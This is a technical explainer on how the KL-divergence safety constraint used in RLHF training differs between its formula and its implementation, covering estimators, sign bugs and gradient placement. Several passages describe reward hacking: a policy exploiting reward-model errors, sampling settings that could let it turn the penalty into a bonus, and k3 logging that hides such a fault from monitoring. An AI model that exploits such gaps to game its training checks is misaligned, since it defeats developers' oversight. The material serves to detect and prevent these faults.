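# Gaps between the mathematical statement of a safety constraint and the code that implements it

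## From a formula to running code

Developers often train large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and an optimizer adjusts the model to raise its scores. They constrain this process to keep it within safe bounds, commonly by requiring the model to stay close to an earlier version of itself. The stated constraint is the formula or rule given in a paper, report or policy, while the implemented constraint is whatever the running code penalizes, limits or excludes. The two can differ without stopping the program or making its output visibly worse.

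*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A penalty discouraged output that strayed from ordinary text. A refactor, which should reorganize code without changing its behavior, introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. As a result, the model optimized for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and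 noticed the problem only after it had finished.

Two flipped signs can leave the text fluent if the second restores the penalty. Suppose the code should maximize r − βd, where r is the reward, d is the drift and β is a positive weight. Negating the whole expression gives −r + βd, which rewards the model for drifting and leads to gibberish. Flipping the penalty's sign as well gives −r − βd, which penalizes drift as intended and reverses only the reward. This is a reconstruction, because Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty lines, but it fits the behavior they describe.

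On that reading, the fluency of the text was good evidence that the penalty worked, but it was not evidence about the reward. Anyone reading for meaning would have seen the fault at once, because the text was maximally bad. The labelers were reading it but could not stop the run, which is why both the paper and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the assembly line. A penalty running at a quarter of its declared strength is harder to notice because the text may look ordinary, and then only comparing the code with the formula will reveal the bug.

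### The objective and its symbols

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and programs add their logarithms instead of multiplying. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, includes an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The original model gives the three response tokens log probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87, or probabilities of about 3.6%, 0.7% and 2.1%.

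In reinforcement learning the model under training is the *policy*, written π. The program draws prompts from a dataset, lets the policy write responses, scores them, and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. The usual objective, from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

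$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is the reward, and 𝔼 is an average. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The second line defines the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the reference model does. Its exact value is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL coefficient β weights the penalty against the reward.

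In Hugging Face's example, one update moves the three log probabilities to −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23. The differences from the reference add up to 0.26 nats. At β = 0.15, the starting value in that code, the penalty is 0.039, which lowers a score of 0.4 to 0.361. Two of the three differences are negative, which is allowed because a single sample can fall below zero even though the true average cannot.

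The objective has a known optimum, where the policy's probability for a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The penalty can still allow large shifts from π_ref. For one summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text. At the optimum, if one response scores one standard deviation above another, the ratio of their probabilities is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the ratio under π_ref. Training may stop well short of the optimum. On a test task with a known reward, their policies had not reached it after two million samples.

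### Why closeness counts as a safety measure

The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy trained to raise it will find its mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on at most 60,000 human choices, compared with two million policy samples. One purpose they give for the KL penalty is to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. When they removed the penalty on a test task that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

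*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how optimizing a proxy reward affects a "gold" reward that stands in for human judgment. It expressed the gold reward as a function of the KL divergence from the initial policy and found that, past a certain distance, more optimization lowers the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formulates the safeguard as a hard limit, where training maximizes the proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below K. As K increases, the gold reward at first grows like √K, then declines beyond some point K*. K* depends on how many human comparisons were used to build the proxy, so a limit borrowed from another project gives little assurance of staying below it.

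In the 2022 paper, however, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. This supports limiting the distance, but gives much less support to the penalty as the best way to do so, since stopping the run earlier might work as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that the penalty restricts how much the policy can learn, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying near a poor reference model holds the policy to poor performance.

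The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists a budget for drift from a trusted reference as a central defense, but practice has partly moved away from it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models have no KL penalty toward a reference model, and that developers of tool-using agents now worry more about drift from the policy that generated the samples. The same lecture shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B whose log contains a KL curve even though the penalty coefficient β was zero. The curve only measures drift, so its presence in a log does not mean that anything was limiting that drift.

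### What happens in one update

The *advantage* measures how much better a sampled response or token did than a baseline. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the simplest algorithms, the parameter change is proportional to the advantage times the gradient of the log probability. The update makes the sampled text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If four answers to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the baseline is the mean reward, 0.25, the first answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each.

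Because sampling takes a lot of compute, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the samples. The *probability ratio* corrects for this difference. It is a sampled token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 for every new batch. Its denominator comes from the recent policy that sampled the batch, not from π_ref, so the policy can move far from the reference model over thousands of batches even if every ratio stays close to 1.

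*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the algorithm used in the 2019 work, multiplies the ratio by the advantage and clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. Once a token's ratio passes the edge of this range in the direction the advantage favors, its gradient becomes zero, but nothing pulls the ratio back inside. PPO also trains another network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages.

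DeepSeek's *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) does not use the value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same resulting advantage. The standard form also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which the optimizer differentiates and minimizes.

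Responses differ in length, but the arrays that hold them are rectangular, so the code needs a *mask*, an array of zeros and ones that marks which tokens count. The code multiplies the per-token numbers by the mask before adding them up, which excludes prompts and padding from the sum. In the open-source training library verl, the response mask is zero for every token after the end-of-text marker. The penalty is zero wherever the mask is zero, however far the policy has drifted on that token.

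### From the formula down to the machines

Nobody can compute the KL divergence in the objective exactly, because it is an average over all possible responses, and there are more than 10¹¹² of them for the 24-token continuations of the 2019 experiments. The first departure from the stated constraint is therefore to replace the divergence with a computable *surrogate*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the usual one, a sum of per-token terms whose average over the policy's own text equals the KL divergence. However, training follows the gradient, and equal averages do not guarantee equal gradients. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) warns that implementations of GRPO may choose a KL term because it is a good numerical estimate and then use it as a loss.

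The next step is the *sample estimate*. The program replaces the average over all responses with an average over a few; Shah and colleagues drew five per prompt in their main experiments. This is valid only if the responses are sampled from π itself. A text generator set to exclude unlikely tokens samples from a different distribution, because of a setting that does not appear in the formula.

Someone then writes the code or, more often, sets options in existing code. To subtract the plain log ratio from the reward in verl, a user must turn on one option and use another to select an estimator. In OpenRLHF, a second library, the user must select the estimator and leave the KL-loss option off. "A KL penalty" in a paper could therefore refer to a term in either the reward or the loss. Small arithmetic details also matter. OpenAI's code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature,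 which controls how random the sampling is, before computing log probabilities. When Hugging Face left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

*Distributed execution* comes last. Large runs spread sampling and training over many machines, and asynchronous systems let some machines continue sampling from an older copy of the policy while others train a newer one. The single π in the formula can therefore correspond to several different policies in the running system. Shah and colleagues find that once the sampler's policy differs from the trainer's, none of the four KL arrangements they study gives an unbiased gradient of the stated penalty.

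### Approximations, undocumented choices and bugs

Some of these differences are deliberate approximations. The developers know that the code departs from the formula, can explain why, and can in principle bound the error. Examples include estimating the KL divergence from samples and Ziegler and colleagues' rule of cutting continuations at the first period after a certain point, which they call a crude approximation to the end of a sentence. Readers who find such an approximation too coarse can dispute it because it is disclosed.

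An undocumented choice is harder to find, because each component may be correct by its own description. Hugging Face's reproduction was affected by one in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter changes. TensorFlow, which OpenAI had used, and PyTorch follow two slightly different formulations from the same original paper. Both call a small stabilizing constant "eps", which no statement of the KL constraint would mention. Neither library had a bug, but early in training the same value of eps produces much larger steps in PyTorch. After the first two passes over identical recorded data, the approximate KL divergence from the starting policy was 0.00237 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.00037 with TensorFlow's. A custom optimizer with TensorFlow's formulation reduced the divergence to 0.00037.

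A bug, such as the 2019 sign error, contradicts what the people who wrote the code intended. Published statements can have bugs too. Ziegler and colleagues print the "loss" for their reward model without its minus sign, so minimizing it as written would teach the model to disfavor the continuations that people chose. Hugging Face's description of the per-token penalty adds β times the log ratio to the score, where the objective subtracts it. Hugging Face's learning curves closely match OpenAI's, so the error is very probably only in the description. An auditor who changed working code to match either formula would introduce a sign error.

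Whether a gap is an approximation, an undocumented choice or a bug depends on who knew about it and whether they wrote it down, not on its size. A factor of six could be any of the three. Developers can defend an approximation with an error estimate, but they should record an undocumented choice, and they have to fix a bug and then check which earlier results it affected.

### Writing a constraint that a program can check

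"We used a KL penalty with β = 0.1" gives the penalty's coefficient but sets no limit on the KL divergence, so a run could violate it only by using a different β. A checkable specification has to name the quantity being limited, the distribution over which it is averaged, its units, its limit and the tokens it covers.

The *quantity* should include both models being compared and the direction of the divergence, since KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) are different numbers. Hugging Face's commentary on OpenAI's code describes β as responding to the divergence from "the previous policy", whereas the formula in the 2019 paper uses the original model. A policy can stay close to the previous policy at every step and still end up far from the original model. The *distribution* means the set of prompts, the policy that generates the responses, and the sampling settings.

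Units can change how strict a constraint is. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library recommends keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10, without giving a response length. Ten nats spread over 24 tokens is 0.42 per token, but over 4,096 tokens it is 0.0024, a far stricter limit. A specification should therefore define the limit as either a sum over the response or a mean per token.

The *limit* is a number together with what happens when the run exceeds it. A fixed β cannot replace a limit, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below. The controller changes β by at most 2% per step, so doubling β takes at least about 35 steps. It steers the divergence toward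 the target but does not cap it. In Hugging Face's reproduction, one run with a larger model reached 17.5 against a target of 6. Outside readers also can't be sure which target was used, since the paper gives 10 nats for the sentiment task and the reproduction lists 6. Both figures may be right for their own runs, because the released code supports only a smaller model.

The 2019 code always sampled a fixed number of tokens, continuing even past an end-of-text marker, and then cut the response at a period before the reward model scored it. The formula does not specify whether the KL sum also stops at the period.

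A specification with all five parts might read as follows, with invented figures:

Every 50 updates, the current policy generates one response to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. For each response, the training engine sums log π − log π_ref over all response tokens up to and including the end-of-text marker. If the mean of these sums exceeds 10 nats, the run stops.

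The run with the flipped sign could well have passed this test, since its penalty was apparently working, so the reward needs a separate check. Hugging Face's FAQ suggests scoring a few plainly positive and negative texts to see whether the reward model separates them. To catch a flip in code that runs after the reward model, the check has to use the value that reaches the optimizer, after every sign, scale and penalty has been applied, and confirm that the better text still gets the higher value.

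## Measuring the KL divergence: noise, bias and negative values

A program that enforces a limit on the KL divergence must use an estimate, because the exact value is an average over every possible response. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) cites a proof that the exact calculation is hard even for some finite-state models, which are far simpler than neural networks.

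Part of the calculation is feasible, however. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the divergence between whole responses as an expected sum of next-token divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

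Here y_{<t} is the text before position t. Each term in the sum is itself a sum over the vocabulary, so a program can compute it exactly. The outer average is over all the texts the policy might have written before t, and can only be estimated by sampling texts.

Most programs save memory by sampling the inner part too. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put current vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the full next-token distributions for one 4,096-token response take about 2.5 gigabytes per model, while the log probabilities of the sampled tokens take 16 kilobytes. Keeping only these log probabilities also makes the code simpler, as Schulman (2020) notes in *Approximating KL Divergence*. This is reasonable if the KL divergence is just a diagnostic, but training code now uses the same shortcut for the penalty itself.

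### Three estimators

For a token sampled from the policy, let r be π_ref/π, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. (This r is not the reward r(x, y).) The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is k1 = −log r. It is *unbiased* because its average over tokens sampled from the policy is, by definition, the KL divergence. It is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does.

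Schulman had often used k2 = ½(log r)² instead. It is never negative, and every sample indicates roughly how far apart the models are. But its average is a different measure of distance, which closely matches the KL divergence only when the two models are similar.

The third estimator, k3, removes this bias by starting from k1 and adding a term that averages zero but tends to cancel k1's noise. Such a term exists because the average of r is known in advance:

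$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\sum_j \pi(j)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}{\pi(j)}=\sum_j \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)=1.$$

So r − 1 averages zero, and −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any number λ. The λ that gives the least noise depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman sets λ = 1 because log r never exceeds r − 1, so the resulting estimator, k3 = r − 1 − log r, can't be negative.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to compare the three. Let the policy's probabilities be (0.9, 0.1) and the reference model's (0.6, 0.4). The true divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats.

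| | π | π_ref | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.000 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average under π | | | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

k2 underestimates the KL divergence by 25% on average, and more samples will not correct this bias. But it also varies the least, so its mean squared error is smaller than k3's up to about 45 samples and k1's up to about 69. Tang and Munos saw the same pattern in a simulation, where k2 was more accurate than k1 for small samples, but its error leveled off because of its bias.

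Schulman compared the estimators on two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, using ten million samples. The means were 0.1 apart in one test and 1 apart in the other. The figures below are divided by the true divergence.

| | Bias at KL 0.005 | Std. dev. at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Std. dev. at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
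| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL divergence is 0.005 nats, k1 needs 40,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value, and k3 needs about 200. At 0.5 nats, k1 needs 400 and k3 about 290, so k3's advantage mostly disappears. The bias of k2 is +25% at 0.5 nats but −25% in the two-token example, so no standard correction would fix it.

Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", and Hugging Face's current TRL documentation, *PPO Trainer*, repeats the phrase beside the k3 option, although k1 is the default. This is not true when the distributions are further apart. For two normal distributions like Schulman's, the variance of k1 is 2·KL and that of k3 is exp(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL. The variances are equal at a KL of about 0.63 nats, and at 2 nats k3's standard deviation is 3.5 times k1's.

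Whether this matters depends on whether the code applies the formula to each token or to the whole response. Implementations usually compute k3 at each token and add up the results, as Shah and colleagues do. Next-token distributions are often close, so k3 tends to work well there. Code can also apply the formula to the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios and can become enormous. For 100 independent tokens like those in the example, the true divergence is 22.6 nats. The standard deviation is 4.6 nats for the sum of the token-level k3 values, 5.4 nats for the sum of the k1 values, and about 10¹⁵ nats for k3 computed once from the whole-response ratio.

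Amini and colleagues measured the whole-response version on real models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16 after aggregation over the prompts. Whole-response k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, even though it is unbiased in theory.

k3 − k1 equals r − 1, so the shortfall of 0.48 means that r averaged 0.52 in these samples instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. Undersampling could have the same effect if the original model put much of its probability on negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model almost never writes.

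### When the reading is negative

The logged value of the KL divergence can be negative even though the true value can't. One cause is sampling noise in k1. In the two-token example, k1 is negative 10% of the time for a single token, 7% of the time when averaged over ten tokens, and about once in 9,000 tries when averaged over 100.

*MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, rejects k1 because subtracting a negative penalty might reward the model artificially. It uses k2 instead, having found little difference in performance between k2 and k3. Individual k1 penalties are noisy, but the concern does not apply to their average when the policy itself samples the text. In the example, token B receives a bonus of 1.386β one time in ten, and token A receives a penalty of 0.405β the other nine times, for an average penalty of 0.226β.

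Noise is also unlikely to push k1 far below zero. For a whole response sampled from the policy, r is never negative and averages 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it reaches e^c is at most e^(−c). The response's summed k1 is −log r, so the same bound applies to the probability that it is −c or lower. Fewer than one response in 22,000 should have a summed k1 of −10 nats or lower. For the mean over n independent responses, the bound is e^(−nc). With 64 responses, a mean of −0.1 nats or lower has a probability below 0.2%. A long run might produce one such mean by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce them repeatedly.

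The other cause of a negative reading is that the text did not come from the policy's distribution. *Top-k sampling* restricts the generator to the k most probable tokens, and *top-p sampling* restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The trainer then often scores the text with the unrestricted probabilities.

Suppose the policy is (0.6, 0.4) and the reference model is (0.9, 0.1), so the true divergence is 0.311 nats. If the generator always picks the top token, k1 is log(0.6/0.9) = −0.405 every time. At β = 0.1, the penalty term then adds about 4 units of reward over a 100-token response, which is large if rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

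The bonus would grow if the policy made its top token less probable, as long as that token remained the most probable. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, k1 could fall as low as about −11.8 nats per token. The generated text would stay the same throughout, so reading samples would not reveal the drift.

Hugging Face describes this danger in the TRL library's training FAQ, which says it can be much easier for a model to exploit the generation settings than to learn the actual reward. The FAQ recommends pure sampling for PPO, with top-k off, top-p at 1 and no minimum length. It reports no run in which a model learned the exploit. How easily an optimizer finds it also depends on how the penalty enters the gradient.

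A minimum length can make the KL estimate negative because the generator blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference model gives that token a probability of 5%, while the policy gives it 95% and scales down all other tokens proportionally. Each token that the generator then forces has a k1 of log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. One version of Hugging Face's FAQ reverses the direction. It describes a policy that gives the end token a low probability and the others high ones, which would make k1 positive. Another version, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, describes the direction correctly. That version also lists padding as a cause, since a policy can learn to give filler tokens very low probabilities if the code fails to mask them.

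In another forum thread, *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports a logged KL divergence of −5,529.82. The user was training a language model to answer questions, with a second model scoring how well each answer fit its question. TRL printed a warning that the negative value might be a precursor of failed training, with a suggestion to check the generation settings. The bound above rules out sampling noise as the cause.

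The cause is not clear from the log, though. The log also showed an average probability ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, where values near 1 are normal, so the policy's probabilities may already have broken down numerically. The user had tried several remedies, including setting a minimum length, which the FAQ lists as a cause. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure.

Text from an older copy of the policy also comes from the wrong distribution, but this error is easier to correct. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, multiplies k3 by the probability ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that sampled the text. Zhang and Ba apply the same weight to other estimators. Amini and colleagues find that common open-source PPO code uses this weight but takes the log ratio between the *old* policy and the reference. The resulting estimate is therefore too low on average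 by the divergence between the current policy and the old one.

Weighting does not correct for truncated sampling, because a token that the generator never picks produces no samples to weight. In the top-token example, the weight is 0.6/1, which changes k1 from −0.405 to −0.243. The excluded token would have contributed the missing 0.555 nats. The DeepSeek developers record which tokens the generator excluded and exclude them from the policy during training as well. If the KL term also uses these restricted probabilities, k1 becomes log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, which is correct for the truncated policy. However, anyone who later runs the model without truncation gets the full policy, which is 0.311 nats from the reference.

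### How k3 hides the fault

A team that sees negative values might switch from k1 to k3, since k3 is supposed to be the better estimator and can't be negative. If the cause is noise, this usually helps. If the cause is truncated sampling, the switch removes the warning but leaves the fault. These are the readings for the policy (0.6, 0.4) and the reference model (0.9, 0.1):

| | Mean k1 | Mean k3 | Mean r | Exact next-token KL |
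|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the policy | 0.311 | 0.311 | 1.00 | 0.311 |
| Top token only | −0.405 | 0.095 | 1.50 | 0.311 |

The value of 0.095 is less than a third of the true divergence, though it looks healthy. According to PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a documentation page for the TorchRL library, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy. On other tokens it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction, but the result is still nonnegative, so TRL's warning about negative values can't appear if the trainer logs only k3.

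### Using the whole next-token distribution

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise without giving up unbiasedness. They still sample responses from the policy, but at each position they replace the sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}}=\sum_t\sum_{j}\pi(j\mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(j\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

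The inner sum covers every token j in the vocabulary. Statisticians call this step *Rao–Blackwellization*, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known, in this case the preceding text. The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance can't exceed that of k1. The estimate is never negative, because every term in the outer sum is a KL divergence. In the two-token example, it is 0.226 whichever token the policy samples. For longer responses, the remaining noise comes from which texts the policy samples.

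In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 cuts the variance roughly in half, so a team would need about half as many responses for the same precision.

Amini and colleagues also fine-tuned 18 models with the method and 18 with the k1-based version, using various values of β. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, 76% used the Rao–Blackwellized version, as did 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. These were small models on one sentiment task, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

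The extra arithmetic is modest, because a language model already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at each prediction. The main obstacle is memory. Zhang and Ba reduce memory use with an estimator that computes the terms for the k most probable tokens exactly and estimates the rest from one sampled token. The estimator is unbiased for any k. They report that with k = 32, a version without the sampled token performed almost as well in training.

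The remainder token is worth keeping when measuring the KL divergence, because the exact part alone can be negative. With the policy (0.6, 0.4), the reference (0.9, 0.1) and k = 1, the exact part is −0.243 nats, and adding the remainder term raises the total to 0.311 nats.

An exact next-token sum also exposes most of the damage from truncated sampling, since it includes tokens the generator excluded. In the faulty case above, it still gives 0.311 at that position. Exact KL is on-policy only for the next token, although Zhang and Ba describe it as always on-policy. The preceding text still comes from the truncated generator, so the sum over a response averages over the wrong texts.

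### What to log

The log should include k1, summed over each response and averaged over the batch, along with its standard error and the number of responses. k1 is noisy, but it is the only one of the three estimators whose sign can reveal a sampling fault. The log should also include the sum of token-level k3 values, which is less noisy. The mean of r over tokens takes almost no extra computation, since it equals 1 + k3 − k1, and it should be close to 1. A mean well above 1, like the 1.5 in the faulty example, is strong evidence that the text did not come from the distribution the trainer is scoring. A low mean is harder to interpret because the sample may have missed rare tokens with very large ratios.

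Every few hundred updates, the team can also compute the exact next-token divergence on a few dozen responses, sampled without truncation from a small set of held-out prompts. Using so few responses avoids most of the extra memory use. The team can then check the sampled-token estimates against the exact value, which does not depend on which next token the generator picked.

The reward model's score, the KL penalty and their total need separate curves. According to Hugging Face's PPO documentation, the total, logged as `objective/rlhf_reward`, should keep rising if training works as intended. It would also rise if the penalty turned into a bonus, so if the total rises while the scores stay flat, the sign of the KL divergence is worth checking. The PPO trainer also logs `policy/approxkl_avg`, which compares consecutive policies and so does not measure drift from the reference model.

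The top-k, top-p, minimum length and temperature settings belong in the same record, along with the number of responses that ended with an end-of-text token. TRL's PPO trainer samples at a temperature of 0.7 by default. The KL divergence between the models in the first two-token example is 0.226 nats at temperature 1, but 0.296 nats if the code divides both models' raw outputs by 0.7, so two runs can log different divergences for the same pair of models.

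## Putting the KL penalty into the update

A program can estimate and log the KL divergence correctly and still push the policy in the wrong direction, because the optimizer uses only the penalty's gradient. The gradient describes how the penalty changes with the policy's parameters.

Tang and Munos described this problem in June 2025 and named the TRL and Open Instruct libraries and the published pseudocode for GRPO among the places it might affect. A month earlier, in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had described a related fault in how GRPO handles samples from an older policy. They derive a correct loss for each of several possible divergences and treat the choice among them as a design question. Tang and Munos instead call the common implementation a bug, because any constraint it imposes is incidental.

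### The term that automatic differentiation drops

Let k(y) be any of the three estimators, evaluated on a sampled token y. Its average under the policy is the sum of π(y)k(y) over the vocabulary. The policy's parameters θ affect this sum in two ways, since they change both how often each token comes up and the value of k for that token. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{score-function term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]}_{\text{path-wise term}}.$$

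Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which traces the arithmetic from the parameters to the loss. It does not trace sampling, because the sampled tokens are already fixed integers when the program computes the loss. A KL penalty in the loss therefore contributes only the path-wise term. If the penalty is in the reward instead, it contributes only the score-function term, because the program treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π.

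For k1, the path-wise term is zero. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient of the KL penalty, while putting it in the loss adds only noise that averages to zero.

The gradient of k2 is k1·∇log π, the same term that k1 contributes when it is in the reward. So k2 has the right gradient when it is in the loss, even though its value is biased. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, derives the same result.

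The gradient of k3 is (1 − r)·∇log π, where r is again π_ref/π. Its average is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), not of the stated penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). Most papers call the first divergence the *forward* KL and the second the *reverse* KL. Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the first, so the order of the two models identifies the divergence more reliably than the name does.

### Seven placements on two tokens

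In the earlier example, the policy was (0.9, 0.1) and the reference model was (0.6, 0.4). Let the policy have one parameter, the log-odds of token A, which is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Raising it increases token A's log probability at a rate of 0.1 and decreases token B's at a rate of 0.9. Each version of the penalty multiplies these rates by a different weight. With k1 in the reward, the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.405 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.386) × (−0.9) = 0.161, which is the true gradient.

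| Penalty | Weight on token A | Weight on token B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.161 |
| k2 in the reward | 0.082 | 0.961 | −0.079 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.072 | 1.614 | −0.139 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.161 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.333 | −3.000 | 0.300 |
| k3 in both | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.161 |

The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient moves the policy back toward the reference and a negative one moves it away. Using k1 in the loss does not constrain the policy at any β. Using k3 pulls the policy back toward the reference almost twice as strongly as the formula requires.

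With k2 or k3 in the reward, the update has the wrong sign because these estimators are never negative, the same property that made them attractive as measurements. The policy produces token B less often than the reference does, so a correct penalty has to raise B's probability. But k3 penalizes token B by 1.614 and token A by only 0.072, so the update makes B rarer still. Acting alone, this penalty would drive token A's probability toward 1 from any starting point above 0.6, and toward 0 from any below about 0.45.

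Tang and Munos give another argument that the constraint from k3 in the loss is accidental. The k3 estimator is k1 plus a noise-reduction term, λ(r − 1) with λ = 1. In the loss, k1 contributes nothing, so the whole constraint comes from the added term and is proportional to λ. Setting λ to 0.5 would halve the constraint, from 0.300 to 0.150, but leave the average logged KL divergence unchanged.

With k1 in the loss, the program would log a correct average KL of 0.226 nats while applying no constraint. The fault becomes visible only when someone varies β, because the KL curve at a large β then looks like the curve at β = 0, apart from noise.

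### Early tokens and later divergence

A real response has many tokens, and each one affects the text that follows and therefore how far the two models diverge later. The true gradient for a whole response accounts for this by giving each token the sum of k1 from that position to the end:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}k1_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

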